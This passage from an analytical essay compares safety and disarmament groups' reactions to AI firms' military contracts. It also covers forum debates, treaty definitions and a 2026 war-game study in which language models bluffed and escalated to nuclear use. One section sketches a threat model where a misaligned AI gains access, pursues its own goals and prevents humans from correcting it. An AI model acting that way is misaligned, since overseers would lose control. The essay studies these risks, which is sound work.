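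This argument depends on how a company enforces a usage policy. The company has to find out that a customer has broken the rules and be able to act on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, use software to flag suspicious ones and close the customer's account. On a classified network this is much harder. For example, if an intelligence analyst asked Claude to rank buildings for an air strike, the question and answer might be secret, and they would stay inside systems that Palantir and Amazon run for the government. Anthropic would probably learn about the request only if somebody with access told it.

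The commenter saw the same weakness in how Anthropic chose its government customers. One factor was an agency's willingness to keep talking to the company, which the commenter considered lip service until Anthropic had a proven way of checking. The commenter ended by accusing Anthropic more broadly of treating AI safety as preventing only unintended harm from AI, and not harm that a customer intended.

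The argument about enforcement gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic could detect misuse, but it doesn't show that the policy had no effect. Claude keeps its training wherever it runs, so it might refuse some requests even on hardware Anthropic doesn't control, although a supplier can also train a government version that refuses less. A contract gives the supplier grounds to object if misuse becomes known, and the supplier can withhold newer models. Many officials also follow written rules when nobody is watching. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to replace its limits with an "all lawful purposes" clause, which it would have had little reason to do if it had thought the limits had no effect.

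The commenter and the Center for AI Safety had noticed much the same problem with usage policies in the same month. The Center for AI Safety raised it about Meta, which had given up control of its model to everyone, and the commenter raised it about Anthropic, which had given up some control to two known partners and a government. Meta's case is plainly the more extreme, but anyone who found a usage policy worthless for Llama could not simply assume that Anthropic's would work on a secret network.

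The post started almost no discussion, and its score and the comment don't show what effective altruists in general thought about the deal. Members may have voted for the post because the news was important, whether or not they liked the deal. People did discuss the deal elsewhere, and there Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended it.

### Google's withdrawn pledge

The Future of Life Institute launched a newsletter about autonomous weapons in March 2024, too late to cover OpenAI's change when it happened. Its readers are mainly policymakers, journalists and diplomats, according to *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (Munro and Hehir, 2026). Munro works on the institute's communications, and Hehir leads its work on military AI.

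On 27 February 2025, about three weeks after Google changed its principles, Munro and Hehir told these readers that the company had "quietly erased" its list of excluded applications. They recalled that employees had protested against Google's cloud and AI services for the Israeli and American militaries, and that Google had denied the services harmed anyone. They regarded the new principles as the company's first explicit step away from its promise not to build AI that hurts or kills people.

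They were also disappointed because of the institute's own research. An independent panel had reviewed six prominent AI companies for the institute's 2024 safety scorecard, and Munro and Hehir wrote that Google DeepMind had been the only one "still holding out on developing AI weapons". That claim is hard to reconcile with the weapons bans that OpenAI and Anthropic, both among the six, still applied to their customers. It is easier to defend if it refers only to companies' promises about their own conduct, such as Google's pledge.

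The newsletter's item on Google came second, after one about UN talks on autonomous weapons planned for May in New York. Munro and Hehir called the movement towards a treaty a "ray of hope" at a time when companies were taking advantage of the lack of regulation of military AI. Like Stop Killer Robots, they did not ask Google to restore the pledge.

The Future of Life Institute's general newsletter, *Meet PERCEY*, went to more than 44,000 subscribers in early March, probably far more people than read this criticism. It covered a chatbot that demonstrates how AI can persuade people, a summit in Paris and a policy brief on AI and nuclear weapons, but not Google's decision. The institute included a link to its autonomous weapons newsletter, which it advertised as having the latest on UN talks "and more", so subscribers who did not follow the link would not have learned that the institute had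 objected.

A single web search found no response to Google from ControlAI, the only other organisation on the list that was checked. This is very weak evidence that the group didn't respond, because it could easily have commented on social media.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised Google more fully than the institute had. He co-directs the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and is one of the best-known researchers to warn that advanced AI could escape human control. In AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), an interview from 6 February, he called Google's decision "unfortunate". He said that Google had adopted its old policy because its employees revolted, and that it was now overriding their views and those of most of the public.

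Russell doubted that Google was motivated by money, because the military market for AI was tiny compared with the consumer and business markets. He thought the company wanted a better bargaining position with a new administration that had removed its predecessor's AI regulations and strongly emphasised military AI. The Pentagon's later awards were modest, which supports his view that money was not the motive. His only evidence about the company's motives was the timing.

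In his AFP interview, Russell raised the concerns of both disarmament groups and AI safety organisations. He said that terrorists could buy small autonomous weapons by the million and order them to kill everyone of a certain age, sex or religion. He also said that AI systems much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, and that governments should demand statistical or mathematical proof of safety.

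### The Pentagon's awards

Almost nothing is known about how safety organisations reacted to the four agreements of June and July 2025. The institute published no edition of its autonomous weapons newsletter between 27 May 2025 and 2 April 2026, so the newsletter did not cover the agreements when they were awarded. By the time it resumed, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had become major news.

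The Future of Life Institute's general newsletter of 3 July 2025, the first after OpenAI's award, had a headline about the US Senate's refusal to stop states from regulating AI. The 1 August edition, the first after the other three awards, had a headline about the safety grades in the institute's latest report cards on major AI companies, and its one-line summary listed an item on how AI increases nuclear risk. The headlines and summaries do not mention the Pentagon, but they cover only a few items from each edition, so the awards may well have appeared further down.

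The Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and the other organisations may also have responded to this event, but we did not search for their responses or for forum threads about it.

### Which safety organisations objected?

The two organisations known to have criticised a change have both asked companies to stop or pause developing the most powerful models. A group that already wants a company to stop building its main product has little to lose by also condemning one of the company's customers.

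The Center for AI Safety, which had reacted less critically, had closer ties to the industry. Industry leaders had signed its statement on extinction, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's xAI, one of the four companies that the Pentagon chose in July 2025. A reader commenting on the organisation's November 2024 newsletter complained that it should have disclosed Hendrycks's role. The complaint was about favourable coverage of Musk's place in Donald Trump's circle, not about defence contracts.

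Three organisations are far too few to show that closeness to the companies made a group less critical. MIRI and ControlAI would be the best test, because both oppose the development of superintelligent AI. If they also said nothing about the defence work, then opposing the companies' main business was not enough to make a group criticise that work.

The Future of Life Institute had a separate reason to criticise Google, because it campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which it considers immoral and a major threat to global security. One of its staff took part in the Vienna conference of April 2024. Its staff have also argued to effective altruists that the subject deserves more attention, having had the impression that parts of the movement doubted its importance. The people who run the treaty campaign criticised Google in the campaign's newsletter, so their criticism is better evidence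 of what disarmament campaigners thought than of what safety organisations usually did.

If the institute counts as a safety organisation, two of the seven criticised at least one change. If it counts as a disarmament group, PauseAI is the only safety organisation known to have criticised any of the changes, and no safety organisation is known to have criticised Google.

### The two camps compared

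The table lists each camp's responses to the four events. If a safety organisation is missing from a row, no search covered it for that event.

| Event | Disarmament and human rights groups | AI safety organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes its military ban, January 2024 | No coalition statement found | PauseAI: critical. Center for AI Safety: mixed. Future of Life Institute: no mention in two newsletters | Lucy Suchman, a member of a disarmament group: critical |
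| Anthropic's deal with Palantir, November 2024 | No coalition statement found | Center for AI Safety: neutral mention | One forum commenter: critical. Evan Hubinger: supportive |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, February 2025 | Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch: critical | Future of Life Institute: critical, in its specialist newsletter. ControlAI: no statement found in one search | Stuart Russell: critical |
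| Pentagon awards, June and July 2025 | No mention in several chapters of the coalition's annual report | Future of Life Institute: no mention in newsletter headlines | Not checked |

The table shows a clear difference between the two camps only over Google, which is a narrower claim than the one usually made. Three disarmament and human rights groups issued statements under their own names within days, while the one safety organisation known to have objected took three weeks. In 2024 the safety organisations were, as far as anyone can tell, no quieter than the disarmament coalition, and PauseAI was the first organisation from either camp known to have protested. "Muted" reasonably describes the safety response to Google. "Supportive" describes Hubinger, and perhaps the Center for AI Safety's comment on OpenAI's cybersecurity work, but not any organisation's response to a defence contract.

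A count like this also gives equal weight to very different acts. PauseAI's protest outside OpenAI's office and the institute's three paragraphs about Google are both listed as "critical", although the protest took far more effort and made a demand. The count leaves out anything safety researchers told the companies privately, which could matter a lot for organisations with contacts there. It also overrepresents groups that publish press releases compared with those that post on social media.

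Length of coverage is a slightly better measure of how much an organisation cared, and it can be compared over time. The Center for AI Safety gave Anthropic's entry into defence work one line in 2024. In 2026 it made the company's conflict with the Pentagon a main item, in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because the later story was much bigger news: the government was by then trying to punish an American AI company. But the agreement that allowed the military to use Claude had been public since November 2024.

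## How did safety researchers who supported the deals defend them?

In November 2024, Evan Hubinger gave the fullest public defence of Anthropic's deal with Palantir in *evhub's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong. Hubinger lists MIRI and OpenAI as earlier employers. At Anthropic he works on alignment stress-testing, which includes looking for mistakes the company might be making about safety.

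Somebody had asked him whether he supported the partnership and thought it reasonable. He declared a conflict of interest, saying that he had shown the text to Anthropic before posting it but that the views were his own. He added that the company had been "extremely forthright" with its staff about the deal, which had not surprised him. His argument comes down to four claims:

1. The US government is an extremely important actor for anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously.
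2. Trying to shut the government out of using AI is not a viable strategy.
3. Safety work suffers if a company must also prevent every way in which the government could misuse its models.
4. There are lines a company should think about very carefully before crossing, but intelligence analysis is not one of them.

Hubinger concluded that the deal was good, not just tolerable. He gave a one-paragraph answer to a question and offered no evidence for any of his claims, so most of the detailed argument is in the replies.

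### Why engage with the government?

Few people in the thread disputed that the government matters, since it can regulate AI companies, help them keep spies out, or build dangerous systems itself. But Hubinger did not explain how selling software to intelligence agencies would reduce catastrophic risk. The official who buys a tool for analysts is probably not the one who would draft a law on testing models, and may have no interest in such a law.

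One commenter suggested a more practical benefit, that Anthropic might gain experience running its models in high-security environments. This matters for safety because someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards.

Another commenter, a self-described "common critic of Anthropic", thought the basics of engaging on defence seemed fine, but was a little worried that working with the Defense Department would damage the company's "epistemics", meaning its ability to think clearly about its own situation. The critic also feared that the government and the public would find it harder to hold Anthropic accountable.

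Rob Wiblin defended Anthropic during the 2026 dispute in 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* He and others in AI safety had argued for years that frontier AI was too dangerous to leave entirely to private companies, but he denied that this committed them to accepting whatever the government demanded. This reasoning also weakens Hubinger's first claim, since the government's importance as a regulator is not in itself a reason to serve it as a customer. Later events can help settle whether government customers became better regulators.

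### Could anyone have kept the government from using AI?

Taken literally, Hubinger's second claim is easy to accept, because Meta had opened Llama to American defence agencies that same week and nobody could have withdrawn it. But Anthropic could have declined the work and left it to others without trying to block the government. If the government could easily have bought elsewhere, a refusal would have achieved little, but the government would also have had little need for Claude.

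Tao Lin, a commenter, thought the deal was probably good but disagreed with Hubinger on this point. Lin wrote that bureaucracy blocks many military projects and that older contractors might win exclusive deals that delayed American military AI by two years or more. If so, a refusal by the leading companies could have had a real effect.

Another commenter replied that the deal's opponents were imagining a government without language models. The commenter argued that if companies refused, the government would more likely build its own on the computers of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Someone answered that this might be better, because the NSA would not sell its models to countries such as Saudi Arabia, it could stop knowledge from leaking to other companies, and people in San Francisco would still regard such work as morally grey at best.

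According to Scientific American, Claude was by public accounts the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, so a refusal by Anthropic would probably have caused some delay. But Microsoft and Palantir had already arranged in August 2024 to offer GPT-4 in classified settings, which suggests a delay closer to months than to Lin's two years. The dates on which rival models entered regular classified use would give a better estimate.

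The Pentagon can also use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to do things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* lists the Act among the consequences that people thought the Pentagon was threatening in 2026. Such a threat does not show how a court would rule or that a company should volunteer, but it supports Hubinger's view that a company cannot count on keeping a determined government away from its models.

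### "Everything-Bagel AI Safety"

Hubinger borrowed this phrase from Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist. An everything bagel has every topping on it, and Klein used the name for American liberals' habit of attaching so many worthy requirements to a public project that they struggle to finish it. For example, a government that wants affordable housing may also require the builder to use small local firms and meet extra design standards. Each requirement is reasonable, but together they can leave a city with less housing.

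Hubinger worried that people would expect AI companies not just to prevent catastrophe but also to rule out "any way that the government could possibly misuse your models". He thought this would distract safety researchers from the larger danger.

The comparison works only if the extra requirement is very burdensome. A ban on using Claude to pick targets need not take anyone away from alignment research, since lawyers and sales staff would negotiate it. Anthropic could lose a contract or some goodwill in Washington, which would be real losses but different from the loss of focus that Hubinger described.

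Hubinger's wording also made the opposing view look more extreme than it needed to be. A critic of the deal could ask Anthropic to prevent a few serious misuses without demanding that it prevent all of them. Anthropic had kept several bans in place for its government customers, and Hubinger accepted that some limits deserved careful thought. He and his critics therefore disagreed about where the limits should be, and the bagel comparison does not help to decide that.

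Another comment on Hubinger's page, in a discussion of what Anthropic should change, supports his third claim better. The commenter wanted companies like Anthropic to give much higher priority to accidents, in which AI does something nobody wanted, than to misuse. Preventing misuse usually means taking sides in a conflict, because the person misusing the AI approves of the result. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction or a permanent loss of human control would be bad, so a safety organisation that focuses on those outcomes can work with people who disagree about everything else, including war.

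This is a good reason for some institutions to specialise, but a weaker defence of a company that sells to one side. A company that supplies an intelligence agency is already involved in disputes over whom the agency should watch, while a research group can stay out of them.

### Had anyone assessed the harm?

Stephen Fowler, another commenter, found Hubinger's explanation "overly convenient" because it did not put Hubinger's job at risk. He asked how long Hubinger had studied the good and bad effects of American intelligence work before deciding that using Claude for it seemed fine, and what future event would make Hubinger call the partnership a mistake.

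Fowler offered a possible answer to the second of these. In this hypothetical case, an American agency uses Claude to analyse social media and mobile phone data, draws up a list of people who sympathise with trade unions, and gives it to a ruler friendly to the United States. The ruler then tortures to death tens of thousands of union activists and their relatives.

The example is a good one because Anthropic's published rules might not have prevented it. The analysis would concern foreigners, so a ban on domestic surveillance would not apply. Claude would not have designed or used a weapon. If American law allowed the agency to collect and share the data, the work could count as legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which the exceptions permitted. It would also not be a catastrophe in Hubinger's sense, because it would not threaten humanity as a whole.

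A supporter of the deal could reply that intelligence also prevents atrocities, and that the agency could have made the list with older software. Both points are plausible, but they are claims about the overall effect of American intelligence work, which Hubinger had not tried to estimate. Historians have studied this work for decades, so he could at least have named the cases he had in mind.

Ben Pace defended Hubinger's decision to post, though not Anthropic. He thought it slightly useful for staff at companies "risking human extinction" to discuss criticism at all, and he thought Fowler was demanding much more research before Hubinger could give an opinion. Pace also found it odd that Fowler had objected to this in particular. He said Anthropic's leaders had almost never publicly debated critics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell about their reasons for building potentially lethal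 AI, so he did not expect a high standard of argument about "far less risky behavior like working with the US military". Fowler agreed that it might be unhelpful to ask for more when Hubinger might have to clear any answer with Anthropic.

Pace's reply helps explain the muted response. He thought the company was endangering everyone alive, so the Palantir deal seemed minor to him. Someone with his views could say little about military contracts and still not approve of them.

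The angriest commenter in the thread did not think the deal was minor, and told anyone involved in the project that they might end up with "the blood of millions of people" on their hands. The commenter argued that if a respected company did this work, engineers in San Francisco would lose their inhibitions about it, and somebody there would eventually sell the best surveillance tools to dictators. As evidence, the commenter cited Facebook's role in the killings in Myanmar, and executions in Saudi Arabia over social media posts that the authorities had found with Western software. Even granting that extinction mattered more than genocide, the commenter doubted that people who had done this would stay motivated to work on preventing extinction. The examples from Myanmar and Saudi Arabia show that commercial software can contribute to atrocities, but not that one company's defence contract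 changes what other engineers are willing to build, which would be hard to measure.

### Does military use make a catastrophe more likely?

The self-described critic of Anthropic made the clearest technical argument for Hubinger's side, writing that risks from AI hardly come from military technology or intelligence analysis at all. A system that escaped human control would be dangerous whether or not its developer had sold it to an army.

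In a reply to the critic, one writer put only about a 15 per cent chance on alignment being easy enough for ordinary training methods to suffice. In that case, the writer argued, things would go well mainly because training shapes how powerful models behave, so training them to be lethal or adversarial would leave more room for things to go wrong. The writer added that researchers understood alignment too poorly to dismiss the obvious thought that "models trained to kill people" would cause more such problems.

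The objection that military work would change a model's goals applies more to training than to use. Claude's work for Palantir's customers would not have changed its goals if they received the same model as everyone else, but the objection would have some force if Anthropic retrained a version for military work. That was plausible, since Scale AI had trained Defense Llama on military doctrine, according to *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments*. Anthropic could settle the question for its own models by describing any special training.

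Another commenter mostly agreed with the critic but thought that some autonomous weapons would make coups and loss of control easier. An officer planning a coup needs forces that will obey, and machines might follow orders that soldiers would refuse. The commenter also valued American security, was unsure of the overall effect, and thought these questions had very little to do with the Palantir deal. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's ban on weapons work was too strict.

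Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that, according to Palantir employees who spoke to a journalist, frontier language models usually made up 10 to 20 per cent of a customised application. Palantir often used them to make its programs easier to operate, or for particular data-mining tasks. This supports the view that the models' work in military software was far from catastrophic. But a model's share of an application is a poor measure of its influence on a decision. A model that only ranks names on a list may matter more than the rest of the program.

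### What did Anthropic's staff say about the contract?

Hubinger had described the deal as using Claude for intelligence analysis, but a commenter objected that the announcement did not limit it to that. The commenter wrote that American agencies also run disinformation campaigns, such as one against vaccines in the Philippines, and that nothing public seemed to stop them from using Claude for the next one. If Anthropic had obtained promises, the commenter argued, it should publish them and explain how it would enforce them.

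A second Anthropic employee, who had checked inside the company because the matter felt personally important, replied that the Palantir partnership was subject to the same terms Anthropic had announced in June. The employee also quoted the bans listed on the company's support page. One covered domestic surveillance, so that ban was public by November 2024.

The objector called the answer a carefully worded "nondenial denial". The support page introduced foreign intelligence analysis with "for example", so Anthropic might have granted other exceptions without listing them. This reading is possible but strained, because the next sentence said that all other restrictions remained. Anthropic could easily have removed the doubt by promising to publish every exception, as the objector proposed.

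The objector had a better point about enforcement. Laws against spying on Americans had not stopped the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, and Facebook's rules had not kept government disinformation off its platform. The objector suggested a few Anthropic employees be allowed to see how agencies used Claude. Probably very few staff had read the contracts, so a colleague's sincere assurance might rest on a summary. The objector also thought a company devoted to keeping powerful systems within limits should treat this as a test case, and that its policy on exceptions failed the test.

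Outsiders had little chance of checking for themselves. Federal agencies generally had to disclose how they used AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt, as Gizmodo's *Palantir Adds an AI Company to Its Arsenal* pointed out.

One commenter doubted that the terms would last, arguing that usage policies were not commitments and that Anthropic would probably allow weapons development if it became highly profitable. Later events partly support both sides. In February 2026 Amodei, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, refused to drop Anthropic's remaining limits under pressure, which is hard to explain by profit alone. But he named only two uses that its Pentagon contracts had never included, one of them mass domestic surveillance. The bans the employee had quoted in 2024 were much broader. This suggests, but does not prove, that the later contracts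 allowed more than the terms staff had used to reassure people.

### Should democracies hold the lead in AI?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a different case a month before the Palantir deal, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He favoured an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI faster than autocracies. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika gave a milder version of this argument in their February 2025 post for Google.

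Hubinger's argument would apply to any government powerful enough to affect catastrophic risk, while Amodei's applies only to democratic ones. Amodei's argument also gives a company a positive reason to do military work, because a coalition cannot gain military superiority from models its armed forces do not have. Hassabis and Manyika said less about why a company should supply the military. They generally preferred that democracies lead in AI, but a country can lead without any particular company selling to its army, so this preference does not settle what Google should supply.

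Many people who worry about catastrophe object that the strategy encourages a race in which each side cuts corners on safety for fear of losing. A commenter on evhub's page wondered whether Amodei's advocacy had made Anthropic partly responsible for a faster international race, asked how winning would lead to lasting security, and wanted the company to seek cooperation with Chinese AI leaders. Another commenter, J Bostock, read the essay as a call for the US government to seek "global hegemony" through AI. That is harsher than Amodei's description of a coalition that shares benefits, but a government outside the coalition might well read the essay the same way.

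*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* argues that secrecy could make the race worse. The post compares defence agreements to a one-way mirror because the armed forces can use every public advance, but the public cannot see what they do with it. Developers usually make a model safe late in training, by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. Rewarding the opposite behaviour could produce a model that specialises in cyberweapons or propaganda. Rival powers would expect this and prepare for it, whether or not it was happening.

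The post acknowledges that there was no known public evidence that companies had shared their models' underlying files with the armed forces, and that outsiders could not test the claim without a leak. It is therefore more an argument for inspection than evidence that anyone has built such a model. A supporter of Amodei would add that restraint by American companies would not end the competition, because Chinese military researchers had already adapted Llama for their own use. But Llama is an American model, so the example also shows how progress in one country can help its rival.

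The size of the American lead is a measurable part of this argument. The post first treated American developers as well ahead, but an August 2025 update withdrew that view because Chinese developers had by then produced models at or near the level of the best available. A narrow lead makes the entente strategy look more urgent to its supporters but makes the promised superiority less likely.

The strategy also assumes that democratic governments will use AI better than autocracies would. In 2026 Platformer argued that parts of the US government were already doing what Amodei had warned about. Amodei acknowledged in his February statement that in a narrow set of cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that some mass surveillance of Americans might currently be legal. He still supported lawful foreign intelligence. But the coalition is supposed to defend freedom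 in other democracies too, and a limit on domestic surveillance doesn't protect a German whose messages an American agency reads.

Amodei's view is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's. Amodei's concern about autocracies is a concern about misuse, and the commenter who wanted companies to put accidents ahead of misuse also blamed much of the reckless racing on fear of what others would do with AI. This person wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began largely because their founders feared that someone else would build human-level AI first and impose their values on the world. Anyone who accepts both defences has to explain why misuse by Beijing is serious enough to justify a race, while most misuse by Washington is a distraction from safety. The best answer is probably that voters and courts can correct a democracy's abuses, whereas an autocracy with the most powerful AI might never lose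 power. That answer is consistent, but it depends on voters and courts still being able to correct the government that buys the models.

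## Did the two camps fear the same harms?

The two camps feared different harms, although some of the same steps could lead to both. Disarmament groups worried mostly about how armies would use software that worked roughly as its maker intended. Many safety researchers worried mostly about a system that stopped doing what anyone intended, and it mattered less to them whether the customer was military or civilian.

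### How does a contract lead to harm?

In a 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* about military AI other than autonomous weapons, Stop Killer Robots warned that armies trying to act faster than their enemies hand software some of the judgement that people used to exercise, such as who counts as a fighter. In its account, the software treats people as data, and the staff who check its suggestions accept them too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. People then die in strikes that nobody properly examined. The coalition believes, on the basis of press reports, that this has already happened in Gaza.

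In *Problems with autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots argues that it would be unjust to hold a person liable for a weapon they could not effectively control, so the relatives of the dead may find that nobody is responsible. The coalition also argues that these weapons make war easier to start, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less opposition at home, and that rival governments then buy similar systems so as not to fall behind. The evidence for these claims gets progressively weaker. The claim about starting wars has some support from armed drones, which states have used in places where they would not previously have used force, but the arms race is more of a forecast.

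None of these steps requires the software to break down, whereas the safety researchers' account depends on a failure. A developer trains a very capable system whose goals differ from the intended ones, and testing misses the difference. Somebody gives the system access to computers, money or equipment. It then uses this access to pursue its own goals and to prevent people from correcting it, and they notice too late to stop it. A defence contract is only one of many ways such a system could get access, which is why one commenter on Hubinger's page could write that AI risk hardly comes from military technology.

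The Future of Life Institute takes the military route to loss of control more seriously. According to its *DoW vs. Anthropic*, the institute and the magazine *Foreign Policy* ran an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 on how AI agents in military and dual-use roles could cause a catastrophic loss of human control. An exercise like this can't show that the outcome is likely, but there are reasons to think a military customer would make it more likely than a bank would. An army might give an agent authority over weapons, secrecy would keep outside researchers from noticing early signs of trouble, and commanders would be reluctant to switch off a system during a war if it seemed to be helping their side win.

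### Three uses of a model

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to condense 400 intercepted messages into one page for an analyst. Disarmament groups would have little reason to object unless someone used the page to decide whom to attack. In that case an omission could be fatal, because the model might drop the only message that mentions a clinic on the target's ground floor, and the analyst would have no reason to look for it. Most safety researchers would consider the use harmless, because a model that only writes summaries can't act on anything. They would worry more about a future model with its own goals, which could mislead readers by leaving things out. Both camps could accept this use but would want someone to check a sample of the original messages.

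The second model ranks forty buildings as targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one. At twenty seconds per building, she finishes in under fifteen minutes. At ten minutes per building, she would need almost seven hours, and the army would lose most of the speed it bought the software for. The benefit of the system therefore conflicts directly with the quality of her review. Stop Killer Robots thinks that a strike with only "nominal human approval" is close to a strike by an autonomous weapon.

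A safety researcher who worries mainly about losing control of AI has much less to say about the ranking, because the model can't launch anything and the officer can turn it off. If forty families die because the ranking was wrong, that is a terrible accident or a crime, but it doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. The researcher may well oppose the ranking as a citizen without thinking that opposing it is a safety organisation's job.

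The third system is a drone that searches an area and attacks without human approval. Disarmament groups want a treaty on this kind of weapon. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against these weapons, but other safety researchers are less sure that they matter. A fleet of a million drones under one command is more worrying than a small drone that recognises trucks, because the fleet could help a general or an AI system to seize power.

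The two camps therefore come closest to agreement on the drone and disagree most about the ranking. That disagreement matters for the defence contracts of 2024 and 2025 because language models were much better suited to ranking targets than to flying drones. Someone who feared only loss of control could see no reason to campaign against target ranking, the most likely lethal use of these models.

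### Why do treaty definitions fit language models poorly?

The drone is also the only one of the three systems that clearly meets the usual legal definitions, such as the short one in *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, quotes a longer definition from a December 2025 draft from the CCW talks. It covers weapons and technological components that work together as one system and can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

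The ranking model falls outside this definition both because it has no weapon attached and because the officer makes the decision. On a plain reading, it would still fall outside the definition if she approved all forty buildings without looking at them.

Negotiators could widen the definition, but it is hard to know where to stop. If it included systems without a weapon, it might also cover maps, weather forecasts and any spreadsheet that a targeting officer uses. A treaty can ban landmines because they have one purpose and inspectors can count them. The same language model might draft emails and rank buildings, so a treaty would have to regulate its use, which usually takes place on a secret network. Some treaty supporters who worry about catastrophic risk have deliberately left target identification out of their proposals where it only assists a human decision.

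The same model can also meet the definition of an autonomous weapon in one system but not in another. Stop Killer Robots points out that an army could connect a decision support system to a platform that strikes every target the system lists. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise commanders, systems that propose plans but can't carry them out, and agents with the authority to act. All three could run on the same model, but only an agent permitted to attack could become an autonomous weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that a system that is not itself a language model may contain one for a particular function, which adds to the confusion. For example, a drone might use ordinary image recognition to find vehicles and a language model to interpret its orders.

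Dorsey and colleagues complain that decision support has attracted less international debate than autonomous weapons, although armies already use it. Stop Killer Robots has similarly told the UN that a treaty on autonomous weapons "alone may not be enough" and asked for further rules to protect meaningful human control. It has not yet explained in comparable detail what those rules should prohibit. It could, for example, propose a minimum review time for each target, or a requirement that officers see the evidence behind a ranking.

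### What do the two accounts share?

In both accounts, the harm comes from behaviour that people fail to predict. Stop Killer Robots argues that nobody can really control a weapon that changes its own behaviour or reaches decisions for reasons its users can't discover. Safety researchers describe the same technical problem in civilian systems, which learn from examples and may behave strangely in situations unlike those examples. War makes this worse because an enemy will deliberately look for such situations. Commanders also want drones that they can predict but the enemy can't, and these are difficult to build.

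If two armies both rely on fast automated systems, a mistake by one can provoke a response from the other before anyone has understood what happened. Stop Killer Robots lists such unwanted escalation among its concerns. Safety researchers also worry about it, because a war between nuclear powers would be a catastrophe.

The camps also describe racing similarly. Each government says it needs more autonomy in its weapons in case its adversary has more, and AI developers feel the same pressure from their competitors. Defence contracts connect the two races, since the Pentagon said in 2025 that it was buying frontier models partly to keep an advantage over adversaries.

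On proliferation, Stop Killer Robots warns that autonomous weapons need no expensive or rare materials, so factories could mass-produce them and armed groups or individuals could get hold of them. Stuart Russell made almost the same argument when he criticised Google, and the Center for AI Safety had a similar worry about downloadable models such as Llama.

Some safety advocates think a treaty on autonomous weapons would give governments practice in cooperating on AI before the stakes become higher. On a podcast about these weapons, the Future of Life Institute asked how the world could manage the long-term dangers of AI if it couldn't even agree that AI should not make the decision to kill. But a reply in the forum discussion *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that a complete ban would set a bad precedent, because advanced AI should be developed safely,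 not banned. Kyle Bogosian, another writer in the effective altruism movement, had argued that its members should not work for a ban on these weapons at all.

Both camps did express disappointment on 21 November 2026, when governments at the CCW talks agreed to spend two more years drafting a possible instrument, without promising that it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quoted Stop Killer Robots lamenting a "watered-down mandate" alongside Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said states had settled for just talking about the issue for a fourteenth year. But the institute already belonged to both camps, so its agreement is weak evidence of what other safety organisations thought.

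### The nuclear war games of 2026

In early 2026 a study of simulated nuclear crises gave both camps something to cite. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

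On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. The models acted at the same time and picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with an option one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

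At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signals such as alerts. A model threatened a strategic strike in 76 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme action the model had picked. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concluded that a model that seems restrained in one test may behave very differently in another.

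The 95 per cent figure soon caused confusion. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to threats, while the Future of Life Institute told its subscribers that the models had chosen to deploy nuclear weapons. Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games and that both sides made nuclear signals in the same share. The institute was right about tactical weapons, but its readers could easily have imagined the destruction of whole countries, which happened in at most three games.

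Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios cover a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effects of the two. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed.

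The scoring is a more serious problem. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won outright. Escalating therefore helped a model win, and no real people would die. The results are better evidence of how models play a game that rewards escalation than of what they would advise a general to do.

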